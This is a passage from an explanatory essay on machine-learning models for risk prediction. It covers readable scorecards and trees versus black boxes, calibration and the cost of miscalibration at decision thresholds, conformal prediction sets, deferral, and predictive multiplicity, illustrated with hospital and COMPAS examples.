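XGBoost is the most accurate, scoring 0.03 higher than the reweighted form and closing a third of that form's remaining gap to a perfect score. But reweighting the current form achieves most of XGBoost's improvement over it, 0.05 out of 0.08, without a black box. The nurses could use the reweighted form without changing how they work, apart from having to add some awkward decimals.

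The AUC here measures how well each model reproduces nurses' judgement in the clearest cases. Only 498 of the 54,207 hospital stays included a recorded fall, and nurses try to prevent falls among the patients who seem most likely to have one, so the researchers didn't use falls as the outcome. They counted a patient as high-risk mainly if, for at least half of the stay, nurses had used six or more special measures, such as a bed alarm or constant observation, in every three-day period. They counted a patient as low-risk if nurses had used at most one, and left out most of the patients in between. XGBoost's AUC could be 0.03 higher because it better predicts falls, or only because it better predicts what nurses do.

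The paper's counts allow a rough check against real falls. The current form puts 183 of the 498 stays with a fall in the high category. The new version with further items puts 249 there, an increase of 36 per cent, but it also raises the number of stays without a fall in that category by 82 per cent, from 7,115 to 12,922. Precautions may have prevented falls in some of these stays, so the counts don't prove that the new points are worse. But an increase in AUC from 0.86 to 0.91 is not enough to show that the new form would prevent more falls. The paper gives no such counts for XGBoost.

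Surprisingly, a fall in the six months before admission, which used to be worth 5 points, is worth none under the new scoring. The other items may already cover what a past fall would indicate, or the nurses' precautions may not depend much on it. A nurse who reads the form can see the zero and ask which explanation is right.

### The asthma rule that passed the test

In the pneumonia project, asthma seemed to lower the risk of death because doctors had given asthmatic patients intensive care. Researchers noticed the pattern by reading a model's rules, so people usually cite the project as an argument for interpretability. It is also a reason for caution about every benchmark in this section, because the dangerous model would have scored better on held-out records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die under intensive care and 20 per cent would die without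 it. A model that has learned the pattern predicts 5 per cent, and its average squared loss on these patients is 0.0475. If a doctor corrects the prediction to 20 per cent, the loss rises to 0.07, because the patients in the test data also had intensive care.

Part of a black box's measured lead could therefore come from patterns that a hospital would want to remove. Benchmark scores alone don't show how large that part is, and it may well be zero for most datasets. It is most likely to matter where people have already acted on the risk the model is supposed to predict, as they had with pneumonia and falls.

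### Photographs

Unlike most columns of a table, individual pixels mean nothing to a person. A 300 by 300 pixel photograph of a bird has 90,000 of them, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of their values, although the bird is the same. A small tree or a scorecard that worked directly on pixels would therefore perform very badly. Even INSEAD Knowledge, which urges companies to try simple models first, accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for tasks such as facial recognition and diagnosis from medical images.

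Researchers have reduced the gap by using a neural network to turn pixels into something a person can name or look at. The bird networks that Rudin describes work from stored examples, and the bird hybrid of Schwartz and colleagues works from named features. Both approaches lost little or no accuracy.

Schwartz and colleagues compared the hybrid with a model that used the same named features, so their result measures the accuracy lost by making the second stage readable, but not the accuracy lost by describing the photograph with those features. This second loss may be small for birds, because birdwatchers have spent a long time naming the marks that distinguish species. It could be much larger for a medical scan if the best clue is a texture that doctors have no word for.

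## Accurate predictions, reliable probabilities and the choice of action

The comparisons between readable models and black boxes mostly measured accuracy. But a hospital that admits patients when their predicted risk reaches 20 per cent also needs the model to be calibrated, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given that risk have the predicted outcome. Neither accuracy nor calibration guarantees the other. For example, a model that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated but useless for sorting them.

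An accurate model can also give unreliable probabilities. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 1 or 99 per cent, and one patient in ten in each group has the opposite outcome to the one predicted. The model is right about 90 per cent of patients, but the two risks should have been 10 and 90 per cent. This error does not change the hospital's decisions, because 1 and 10 per cent are both below its threshold for giving a patient a bed. If a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 5 per cent, and the hospital would send home all the patients given a 1 per cent risk, even though their actual risk of 10 per cent would justify a bed.

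Simeone suggests a graph that shows both accuracy and calibration. One curve shows the distribution of predicted risks among patients who deteriorated, and the other shows it among those who recovered. The model is accurate if the curves barely overlap. Calibration depends on the curves' relative heights after each is scaled by how common its outcome is. At a predicted risk of 30 per cent, for example, the curve for deterioration should make up 30 per cent of the combined height.

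### What the Brier score adds up

The Brier score is the average squared loss of a model's probabilities, so a lower score is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

Here is a model with only two predictions, with invented numbers:

| Patients | Predicted risk | Share who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 20% |
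| 500 | 50% | 40% |

- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the prediction and the share who deteriorated. Both gaps are 0.1, so it is 0.01.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, which is 30 per cent. Both gaps are again 0.1, so it is also 0.01.
- Base uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the score from predicting 30 per cent for everyone.

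The total is 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.21. The model separates the patients, but its miscalibration cancels the benefit, so it scores no better than a constant forecast. Changing the predictions to 20 and 40 per cent removes the miscalibration and lowers the score to 0.20.

Even so, the uncorrected model can lead to better decisions than the constant forecast. Suppose a miss costs 2 units instead of 4, which makes the threshold one third. With a constant forecast of 30 per cent, the hospital sends all 1,000 patients home, and the 300 misses cost 600 units. With the model, it admits the second group, and the 100 misses and 300 false alarms cost 500 units. Correcting the probabilities changes none of these decisions. At the hospital's usual threshold of 20 per cent, all three sets of predictions lead to a cost of 700 units. The Brier score may rank the predictions differently from these costs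 because it reflects errors at every possible threshold, while a hospital normally uses only one.

### The price of a wrong probability

Suppose that patients with a reported risk of 15 per cent actually deteriorate 25 per cent of the time. The hospital sends them home, at an expected cost of 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit each. Admitting them would have had an expected cost of 0.75 units, so the wrong probability adds 0.25 units per patient.

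Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the general formula. If the reported probability and the true rate are on opposite sides of the threshold, then

cost of miscalibration = (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm) × |true rate − threshold|

In the example, the loss is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. If the reported and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold, the loss is zero. The formula doesn't include the size of the error in the reported probability, so a report of 1 per cent would have caused the hospital the same loss as a report of 15 per cent.

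A model can therefore be badly calibrated without making decisions worse. The model in the earlier reliability table had an expected calibration error of 4 points, and a gap of 22.5 points for the 40 patients at highest risk. Those patients should get beds whether their risk is 75 per cent or 52.5 per cent, because both figures are above the hospital's threshold of 20 per cent. If each bin is treated as a single prediction, correcting the model would not improve the hospital's decisions at that threshold.

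The calibration error still limits the possible loss. When the threshold lies between the reported probability and the true rate, the true rate is closer to the threshold than to the reported probability. An average error of 4 points can therefore cause a loss of at most 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 units per patient. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a limit of this kind holds for any decision with bounded losses, but that it is loose.

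Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their formula on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. In this setting, a platform loses reputation if it leaves up hateful posts and loses users if it removes harmless ones. The estimated loss from miscalibration at the chosen threshold closely tracked how much recalibration helped, with an r² of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The expected calibration error and three similar measures predicted this benefit very poorly. A hospital deciding whether to recalibrate should therefore look at the calibration curve around its own threshold.

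### What recalibration can repair

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating a model and then applying the usual threshold is the best use of its output alone. Someone who sees only the reported number can't distinguish between patients who share it, so the best she can do is choose one action for all of them. The true rate of the outcome in that group determines which action has the lower expected loss, and recalibration replaces the reported number with that rate.

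The hospital could get the same decisions by moving its threshold. If patients with a reported risk of 12 per cent deteriorate 20 per cent of the time, it can start admitting at 12 per cent. This works as long as the true rate never falls as the reported risk rises, and it needs the same data as recalibration. But a moved threshold helps only the decision-maker it was set for. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a rain forecast that one person uses to decide about an umbrella and others use to plan a party or turn off the sprinklers. With a calibrated forecast, each person can choose a threshold based on their own losses from each outcome, and can work out in advance the average loss to expect from their decisions.

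Recalibration usually reduces accuracy little, if at all, because the common methods keep cases in the same order. If a higher reported risk always becomes a higher corrected risk, the AUC stays the same. Isotonic regression can turn close predictions into ties, which may change the AUC slightly. When there are several possible answers, many modellers use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This raises or lowers the model's confidence without changing its top answer.

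Recalibration mainly requires cases that the model wasn't trained on, drawn from the population where the hospital will use the model. Computing time hardly matters. In the hate-speech tests, isotonic regression was at least ten times faster than the other recalibration methods, including two recent and more elaborate ones, and it improved decisions more. A modeller with enough held-out cases therefore has little reason to accept bad probabilities for the sake of accuracy.

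### What stays hidden behind a score

Recalibration can't separate patients who have the same score but different risks. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a calibrated risk of 25 per cent, but half of them have a true risk of 5 per cent and the other half 45 per cent. The hospital admits them all, at an expected cost of 0.75 each. If it could tell the two halves apart, it would send the first home at an expected cost of 0.2 each and admit the second at 0.55 each, for an average of 0.375. Failing to distinguish them therefore adds 0.375 units per patient to the expected cost, which is more than miscalibration added in the earlier example.

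Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of the true risks behind a score its grouping loss, and they prove limits on how much it can cost. Let v be that variance, c the calibrated probability, t the threshold and k the sum of the two error costs. The excess cost is at most

(k / 2) × (√(v + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

and, if c is at or above t, it is at least

k × (v − (1 − c)(c − t))

or zero if that is negative. In the example v is 0.2² = 0.04, so the cost must be between about 0.01 and 0.39 units. The range is wide because a similar variance can be harmless. If 15 patients in 16 had a risk of 20 per cent and the other was certain to deteriorate, v would be 0.0375, and admitting everyone would still be right.

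When the calibrated probability is exactly at the threshold, the range is narrower and higher, and a variance of 0.04 causes a loss of 0.2 to 0.5 units. So hidden differences matter most for patients the hospital was already unsure how to treat.

Nobody observes true risks, so the variance has to be estimated. One method divides the cases that share a score into regions according to their inputs, then compares how often the outcome occurs in each region. This method finds only part of the variance, but its estimates still predicted the gain that better methods would add to recalibration with an r² of about 0.5. The r² was at most 0.1 for the Brier score, the AUC and the calibration error.

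Those better methods use the inputs again, for example by retraining part of the model. They improved decisions more than recalibration did, but some took millions of times as much computing. Recalibrating separately in each region, which is a form of multicalibration, takes less computing than these methods. Gopalan and Hu describe a stronger result, that if a model is multicalibrated over a rich enough collection of groups, decisions based on it can do as well as the best rule in a class of rules, for many losses at once. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this, as the constant forecast shows.

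After recalibration, the Brier score in the two-group example was 0.20. Some of that may be grouping loss, which a better model could remove, and the rest is chance. The score alone is not enough to determine how much is due to each.

### When the top answer was the better guide

Some new models return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, so that other software can act on them directly. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, tested whether acting on those probabilities pays. One task was to give a customer's support ticket a priority from 0 to 4, following a stated rule. Setting the priority too low cost 2 units per level, and setting it too high cost 1. The researchers compared the cost of using each model's most probable answer with the cost of using the answer that had the lowest expected cost:

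| Cost per 10,000 decisions | Most probable answer | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (commercial model) | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev, 4 billion parameters | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 13,580 | 9,860 |

Using the probabilities made decisions much worse with the two most accurate models, but much better with the smaller versions of Kev, an open model. Decisions also seemed to improve with two versions of another model, Laya, but those gains could have been due to chance.

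The cause was underconfidence. Suppose the right priority for a ticket is 2, and a model gives 60 per cent to level 2 and 40 per cent to level 3. Choosing 2 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units, and choosing 3 has an expected loss of 0.6, so the software chooses 3. But if level 2 is right for 95 per cent of such tickets, the true expected losses are 0.1 and 0.95, and 2 is the better choice. In another task, missing a phishing email was counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for flagging an email was a phishing probability of 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a probability above this threshold, and the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of which were legitimate.

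None of this contradicts the case for minimizing expected cost, which assumes calibrated probabilities. If the probabilities were fully calibrated, using only the most probable answer could not lower the average cost compared with using all of them, because that answer comes from the same probabilities. Calibrating them would take more than one correction per model, because Sharma and colleagues found that the same model could be underconfident on one question and overconfident on another.

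The result also depends on the task. The researchers generated the tickets from templates and set each priority by a rule, so a good enough model could be right almost every time. No model can do that for pneumonia patients, and a hospital that acted on the most probable answer would send home everyone with a risk below 50 per cent. When outcomes are that uncertain, the hospital needs the probabilities and should correct them, despite the effort. A company sorting tickets can try both policies on a few hundred labelled cases and keep the cheaper one.

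### Probabilities for averages, sets for guarantees

Someone who wants the lowest average loss needs probabilities rather than a prediction set. If the probabilities are calibrated, they are enough to find the best action available from the model's output. For example, a patient with a 15 per cent risk of deteriorating and one with a 50 per cent risk both get the same 90 per cent prediction set, which contains "recovers" and "deteriorates". The hospital should send the first patient home and admit the second, but it cannot tell them apart from their sets.

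Other people care less about the average than about a limit they can rely on. They want the cost of a decision to stay below some ceiling with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and they want that ceiling to be as low as possible. In finance this is called optimising the value at risk. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that prediction sets are enough for this purpose. Simeone gives a short version of the proof for a single case, which has two steps:

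1. Take any set that contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 90 per cent. For each action, find the highest cost it could have for an outcome in the set, then choose the action for which this worst cost is lowest. Call that cost w. Whenever the true outcome is in the set, the cost is at most w, so w is a ceiling that holds with a probability of at least 90 per cent.
2. Now suppose that someone who knew every probability could achieve a ceiling of w* at best. Collect all the outcomes for which her action costs no more than w*. By definition they have a total probability of at least 90 per cent, so they form a valid set. Applying the worst-case rule to this set guarantees a ceiling no higher than w*.

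So a decision-maker loses nothing by relying on a well-chosen set. Kiyani and colleagues extend the result to the weaker guarantee of conformal prediction, which holds on average over patients. They also show that the worst-case rule gives someone who knows only the set and its guarantee the best protection against the least favourable population.

However, the second step used the probabilities and the costs to choose the set. A set chosen without regard to the costs still gives a guarantee, but perhaps a poor one. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that starts from a model's estimated probabilities and adjusts a single number on held-out cases, so that the guarantee holds even if the estimates are bad.

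### How bad is the other 10 per cent?

Under the worst-case rule, the hospital would send home every patient with a risk of up to 10 per cent, since a set containing only "recovers" is then right often enough. It would admit everyone else, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. It would make the same choices whether the loss from a miss were 2 units, 4 or 400. With a loss of 400, sending home a patient with a 5 per cent risk has an expected loss of 20 units, against 0.95 for admitting her, but the hospital would still send her home.

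Simeone points out that the guarantee limits how often failures happen, not how bad they are. He suggests also looking at the average loss in the worst 10 per cent of cases. For a patient with an 8 per cent risk and the usual loss of 4 units, the guaranteed ceiling on the loss from sending her home is zero. But in the worst 10 per cent of cases, the average loss from sending her home is 3.2 units, compared with 1 unit for admitting her.

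Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, build the size of failures into the rule. Suppose all one knows is that the set contains the truth with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The worst case for an action is then a 90 per cent chance of the costliest outcome inside the set and a 10 per cent chance of the costliest one outside it. If the outside outcome is the worse of the two, the expected cost is

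worst cost inside + 0.1 × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside)

and otherwise it is just the worst cost inside. The best action is the one for which this figure is lowest. For a patient whose set contains only "recovers", it is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for sending her home and 1 for admission, so she goes home. If a miss cost more than 10 units, she would get a bed.

Both teams tested their rules on chest X-rays showing healthy lungs, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. Kiyani and colleagues first chose the action with the highest expected utility according to calibrated probabilities, which meant doing nothing in more than 60 per cent of COVID-19 cases. When they instead used prediction sets with a permitted error rate of 2 per cent, the share fell below 10 per cent, and average utility fell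 by less than 5 per cent.

The utilities explain much of the apparent strength of this argument for sets. Doing nothing scored 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while more tests scored 4 for the healthy patient and 8 for the one with COVID-19. If those were the only two possible conditions, doing nothing would be best until the chance of COVID-19 reached 43 per cent, a threshold few doctors would accept. Anyone alarmed by the missed cases probably thinks they are worse than these scores reflect, and could change the scores.

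Wang and Dobriban did change it, multiplying the loss from serious mistakes by ten. The same calculation then gives about 6 per cent instead of 43. The rule based only on the contents of the set did badly at higher permitted error rates, because it did not account for the extra loss. Their own rule almost eliminated the worst mistakes, and its average loss was close to that of acting on calibrated probabilities. They derived the rule by assuming that the set's guarantee holds for every patient, which no method can ensure in general, so the case for using it with ordinary sets rests on these experiments.

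### What a set leaves out

Hullman and colleagues' more basic objection is that a prediction set does not indicate which of its members are more likely, so there is no single correct way to use one to get the best average result. Suppose three illnesses account for 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of cases, and a patient's 95 per cent set contains only the second and third. One doctor might keep the usual proportions between those two and give the second illness a probability of 63 per cent. Another might split the probability evenly and give it 50 per cent. If treating the second illness is worthwhile only when its probability is above 60 per cent, the first doctor will treat the patient for it and the second will not.

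Neither doctor is using the set quite correctly. The right probability is the share of patients with exactly this set who have the second illness, and the set doesn't contain this share. Someone who already knew how the patient's measurements relate to her illness would have no use for the set. Hullman and colleagues conclude that whether a set helps depends on what its user knows, and suggest that sets may be most useful for narrowing down what a busy doctor has to consider.

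They also find that following a model's calibrated probability can lead to worse decisions than following a doctor's own judgement. This happens when the doctor notices something informative enough that isn't in the records, such as how ill the patient looks. Ideally she would have a probability that was calibrated given both the model's prediction and her own, but few hospitals record the doctors' predictions needed to calculate one.

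The objection about likelihood applies only to sets shown without probabilities. A hospital can usually show both, because most methods build the set from a model's probabilities. If the probabilities are well calibrated and people can agree on how bad each outcome would be, the set adds little to the choice of action. The set is more useful when nobody trusts the probabilities, since its guarantee doesn't depend on their accuracy, or when a regulator or hospital board wants a fixed limit on how often something goes wrong.

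### Leaving a case to someone else

Both approaches assume that the model has to decide every case. With deferral, which researchers also call selective prediction, it decides only the cases where it is sure enough and passes on the rest. To see what this achieves, sort the cases from most to least certain and calculate the error rate among those decided so far. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients:

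| Patients | Errors among them | Share decided so far | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 most certain | 6 | 60% | 1% |
| Next 200 | 14 | 80% | 2.5% |
| Next 100 | 20 | 90% | 4.4% |
| 100 least certain | 40 | 100% | 8% |

Researchers judge these systems by plotting the last two columns as a curve. They usually call the share of cases decided "coverage", which differs from the coverage of a prediction set. If the model's 80 errors were the cases it was least certain about, it could decide the other 92 per cent without a mistake. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the gap between the real and the ideal curve to five sources, including chance in the outcomes and errors in the ranking of cases. Calibration alone can't fix the ranking errors, because a correction that keeps the cases in the same order doesn't change the curve.

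A badly calibrated model can still tend to give lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Jev's probabilities were too low on every question in the main calibration tests, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as any other model's on each question. It did worse when information was missing. When Sharma and colleagues removed a fact from the tickets so that two priorities were equally defensible, Jev still gave one of them an average probability of 89 per cent. Deferring only the cases where its confidence was low would have missed most of these tickets.

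The curve counts all errors equally, so the hospital can't use it to choose which cases to pass on and needs to compare costs instead. If the hospital decides a case itself, the expected cost is the smaller of 4p and 1 − p. Earlier, a senior doctor's review cost 0.4 units and was always right, so it was worthwhile for risks between 10 and 60 per cent. If her mistakes add an average of 0.2 units, review costs 0.6 in total and is worthwhile only between 15 and 40 per cent. That range surrounds the decision threshold but leaves out patients at 50 per cent, whose outcomes are the hardest to predict. If her mistakes added 0.4, the total would be 0.8, the most the hospital can expect to lose by deciding for itself, so review would never be worthwhile.

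A second model can take the place of the senior doctor. In the phishing task, Sharma and colleagues passed the least certain third of answers from the English version of Laya to Jev, which closed half of the accuracy gap between the two models. If cost were proportional to the number of answers, this would cost a third as much as using Jev for everything. But each request contained several questions, and nearly every request had at least one uncertain answer and so still needed a call to Jev. A call with just one question cost more than 40 per cent as much as a call with all of them.

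Deferral can also be abused. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can artificially lower its confidence on chosen groups while keeping its overall accuracy high. A lender could use this to leave unwanted applicants waiting for a review without formally refusing them. The model would be right about those applicants more often than its stated confidence implies. An auditor could therefore detect the manipulation with a calibration test if the test data included enough people like them.

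## Can a model be both readable and clear about its uncertainty?

A calibrated risk of 70 per cent is accurate for the patients who get that figure as a group, but not necessarily for any one of them. Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, add that people usually don't know who those patients are. If a neural network gives an 80-year-old woman a risk of 70 per cent, the others with that figure might include young people with kidney disease and people who have just had surgery. Her doctor can't tell whether she resembles them. Torabian and Urner conclude that, for most complex models, calibration is meaningless to the user.

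A hospital that applies one threshold to every patient doesn't need to know which patients share a predicted probability. If the probabilities are calibrated, its average cost will be what it expects. Knowing the group matters more when a doctor has to judge one patient. If she knows that the probability is for people over 65 with low blood oxygen, she can consider whether her patient looks worse than most of them.

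### Five properties and a theorem

Torabian and Urner list five properties that people want from a model that gives probabilities:

1. **Calibration.** Predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs.
2. **Accuracy.** Some cut-off turns the predictions into the most accurate labels possible.
3. **Closeness to the true probabilities.** Ideally, each prediction equals the true risk for patients with those inputs.
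4. **Few, recognisable groups.** The patients who share a prediction form a group that a person can identify, and there are not many groups.
5. **Correct ordering.** A patient with a higher true risk never gets a lower prediction. The ordering is strict if patients with different true risks also never get the same prediction.

A model can be calibrated and accurate and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose half of all patients have a 10 per cent risk of not recovering, the other half have a 30 per cent risk, and a model gives everyone 20 per cent. The model is calibrated, and its label of "will recover" for everyone is the most accurate one possible, but its risk estimate is wrong for every patient.

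Torabian and Urner prove that a model matches the true probabilities exactly if and only if it has both calibration and strict ordering. A model that matches them has both properties. Conversely, if a model has both, all the patients with a prediction of 30 per cent must have the same true risk, because strict ordering means that patients with different true risks get different predictions. Calibration means that 30 per cent of these patients deteriorate, so the risk they share must be 30 per cent. The same argument works for every other prediction.

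A model with few groups usually can't match the true probabilities. For example, a tree with four end groups can make only four different predictions. If patients have more than four different true risks, some patients with different risks must get the same prediction, however well calibrated the tree is.

### What a small tree blurs

The decision tree described earlier asks about blood oxygen, and then about breathing rate or age. Suppose it is perfectly calibrated and sorts 1,000 patients like this:

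| Group | Patients | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, fast breathing | 100 | 45% |
| Low oxygen, normal breathing | 100 | 25% |
| Normal oxygen, aged 80 or over | 200 | 15% |
| Normal oxygen, under 80 | 600 | 4% |

A hospital can report each prediction as a count, such as "45 of the 100 patients with low oxygen and fast breathing deteriorated". A doctor can then see the risk, which patients it applies to and how many cases it is based on.

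If the hospital keeps only the question about oxygen, two groups remain, with risks of 35 per cent and 6.75 per cent. This tree is easier to remember and still perfectly calibrated, but it no longer separates the over-80s from younger patients with normal oxygen. At the hospital's usual threshold of 20 per cent, that changes no decisions. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 10 per cent, and a hospital using the smaller tree would send home all 200 over-80s with normal oxygen. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, the 30 who deteriorated would add 270 units, compared with 170 if the hospital had admitted all 200.

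Simplifying a model can make it look better calibrated. Torabian and Urner prove that merging two groups, and giving them the average of their predictions, never increases the calibration error. Suppose the tree had predicted 50 and 20 per cent for the two groups with low oxygen, instead of the correct 45 and 25. Each prediction would be 5 points off, but the merged group would get 35 per cent, which is exactly right. The errors cancel out, so calibration improves without any new information about the patients, while the average squared error of the predictions rises from 0.220 to about 0.228.

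To see what readable groups cost in practice, Torabian and Urner compared an ordinary decision tree with three calibration methods on 36 public datasets. Two of these, a logistic correction and isotonic regression, adjusted the output of a support vector machine, which is a black box. The third, a calibration tree, fits a separate correction within each end group of a tree. The table gives the number of datasets on which each method came first, counting ties for every winner:

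| | Squared error | Share correct | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic correction | 21 | 22 | 27 | 7 |
| Isotonic regression | 25 | 24 | 28 | 14 |
| Calibration tree | 31 | 31 | 32 | 26 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 24 | 24 | 19 | 21 |

The ordinary tree is competitive except on the AUC, where it scores lower because it can't rank patients within a group. The calibration tree is better on all four measures, but it gives so many different predictions that nobody could recognise the groups of patients who share them. Torabian and Urner think the ordinary tree's readability makes up for its lower scores. We can't tell from these counts of wins whether that's right, because they don't show how large the differences were. Some of the trees may also have been too big to read, because cross-validation chose their size.

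Torabian and Urner devised a measure that compares each prediction with the average outcome in its end group, and the ordinary tree scored best on it on each of the 36 datasets. But this measure penalises a calibration tree for giving different risks to patients in the same end group, even when those risks are right.

### Two scorecards, one patient

A count of similar patients doesn't reflect the possibility that another, equally accurate tree might have put this patient in a different group. The Rashomon argument for simple models depends on there being many good models, but having many also makes the choice of any one of them partly arbitrary.

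*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as cases where models that perform almost equally well give conflicting predictions. It measures this with ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, and discrepancy, the largest share whose predictions would change if a single competitor replaced the chosen model.

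Their own small example has 100 cases, adapted here to patients. Suppose two drugs are safe together but harmful alone, so patients deteriorate if they take exactly one of them. Four scorecards give or subtract one point for each drug:

| Drugs taken | Patients | Actual outcome | Scorecard 1 | Scorecard 2 | Scorecard 3 | Scorecard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | Recover | Recover | Recover | Recover | Deteriorate |
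| A only | 25 | Deteriorate | Deteriorate | Recover | Deteriorate | Deteriorate |
| B only | 25 | Deteriorate | Deteriorate | Deteriorate | Recover | Deteriorate |
| Both | 25 | Recover | Deteriorate | Recover | Recover | Recover |

Each scorecard gives the wrong prediction for 25 of the 100 patients, and no scorecard of this kind can do better. Any two of the scorecards give different predictions for 50 patients, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. Every patient's prediction depends on which scorecard is used, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent.

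The reasons conflict too. Scorecard 1 adds a point for each drug, so drug A appears harmful to a patient who takes only that drug. Scorecard 2 adds a point for drug B but subtracts one for drug A, so drug A appears protective for the same patient. A doctor with only one scorecard could follow it perfectly and see no sign of the conflict.

Reporting probabilities would show some of the uncertainty. A logistic regression on the two drugs would give all 100 patients a risk of 50 per cent, which is calibrated. But a doctor might conclude that the outcomes are random, even though a decision tree that splits on both drugs would predict every one correctly.

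Marx and colleagues found similar conflicts in the re-arrest records that ProPublica collected for its study of COMPAS. They found the linear model with the lowest possible training error, 32.7 per cent. Then, for each defendant, they searched for the most accurate linear model that gave that defendant the opposite prediction. For 44 per cent of defendants, that model's error was within one percentage point of the lowest. One model within that margin disagreed with the best model on 17 per cent of predictions.

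For one defendant, the opposing model had exactly the same training and test error as the original. Being 25 or younger added 0.5 points to the score in one model and 10.3 in the other, on the same scale. A judge could have clearly understood from either model how age affected the score, but that understanding would have depended on which model the judge read.

The accuracy of two models limits how often they can disagree. When they disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Models with error rates of 32.7 and 33.7 per cent could disagree about up to 66.4 per cent of defendants, while for error rates of 2 and 3 per cent the limit would be 5 per cent.

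### How often good models disagree

Across eight datasets on crime and court appearances, Marx and colleagues found ambiguity between 4 and 53 per cent. In the data on violent re-arrest, ambiguity also differed by race, at 72.9 per cent for African-American defendants and 37.2 per cent for white defendants.

More recent work has made such measurements easier. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm that lists every near-best small decision tree. It found more than two million for the COMPAS data, and these gave conflicting predictions for about 52 per cent of people. Just 500 trees from repeated training revealed conflicts for 48 per cent. Other tests showed that retraining on random samples of the records helps, because changing only the settings and random seeds misses many conflicts.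 In those tests, however, models counted as "comparable" even if they were up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best, which is a generous margin.

Black-box models can also give conflicting predictions for the same case. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks on medical images. For each task and type of network, they made 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The copies gave differing diagnoses for 1.2 per cent of blood cell images with one type of network and for half of the breast ultrasound images with another. The ultrasound task had only 546 training images. Using a larger network for that task raised accuracy from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent and made the diagnoses more consistent. When a larger network was no more accurate, consistency barely changed.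 Forecasts over time may vary even more between models. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports that on most of its datasets some pair of near-best models disagreed substantially at almost every point.

Conflicting labels don't always indicate a serious problem. If ten models put a patient's risk between 19 and 21 per cent, their labels conflict on whether to admit her, but either action has an expected cost of about 0.8 units. If they range from 5 to 80 per cent, the choice of model matters a lot. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts the people whose estimated risk could change by at least a chosen amount. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) includes a simpler measure, the range of probabilities that near-best models give to one person.

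Labels also don't distinguish chance from ignorance. In an artificial test, Frohnapfel and colleagues made the outcome a coin toss for half of the cases and counted those cases as the ones with the most conflict. But models that returned probabilities could have agreed on 50 per cent for all of them.

How much models disagree depends on which models are considered. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) illustrates this with a new case far from all the training data. Straight-line models that fit the data mostly give similar predictions for it, but models that allow curves do not. A hospital that considers only scorecards may therefore see little disagreement because it has already ruled out most of the alternatives.

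### Averaging, and making models agree

The usual way to express this doubt is to average the predictions of an ensemble and report how much its members disagree. But the doctor then no longer has a short model to read. Five trees with four end groups each can sort patients into as many as 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, each with its own average.

Averaging does less harm to the readability of additive models. If the hospital averages their scores before converting them into probabilities, the result is another additive model, with one average curve for each input. The hospital could show how much the models differ by drawing a band around each curve. A doctor could read these bands, but they alone would not give the uncertainty of the total score, because an error in one curve may offset an error in another.

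Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to remove the disagreement instead. They start from the idea that if two models differ widely about a set of patients, at least one must be wrong about them, and held-out cases may show which. Suppose one model gives 100 such patients an average risk of 40 per cent, another gives them 20 per cent, and 36 of them deteriorate. The second model is further off, so the method raises its predictions, partly towards the 36 per cent and partly towards the average of all the models. If that average is 30 per cent and both targets count equally, the correction is

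0.5 × (36 − 20) + 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 13 points

which leaves the two models 7 points apart instead of 20. The method keeps a correction only if it improves the Brier score on these held-out patients, and then moves on to other pairs that disagree.

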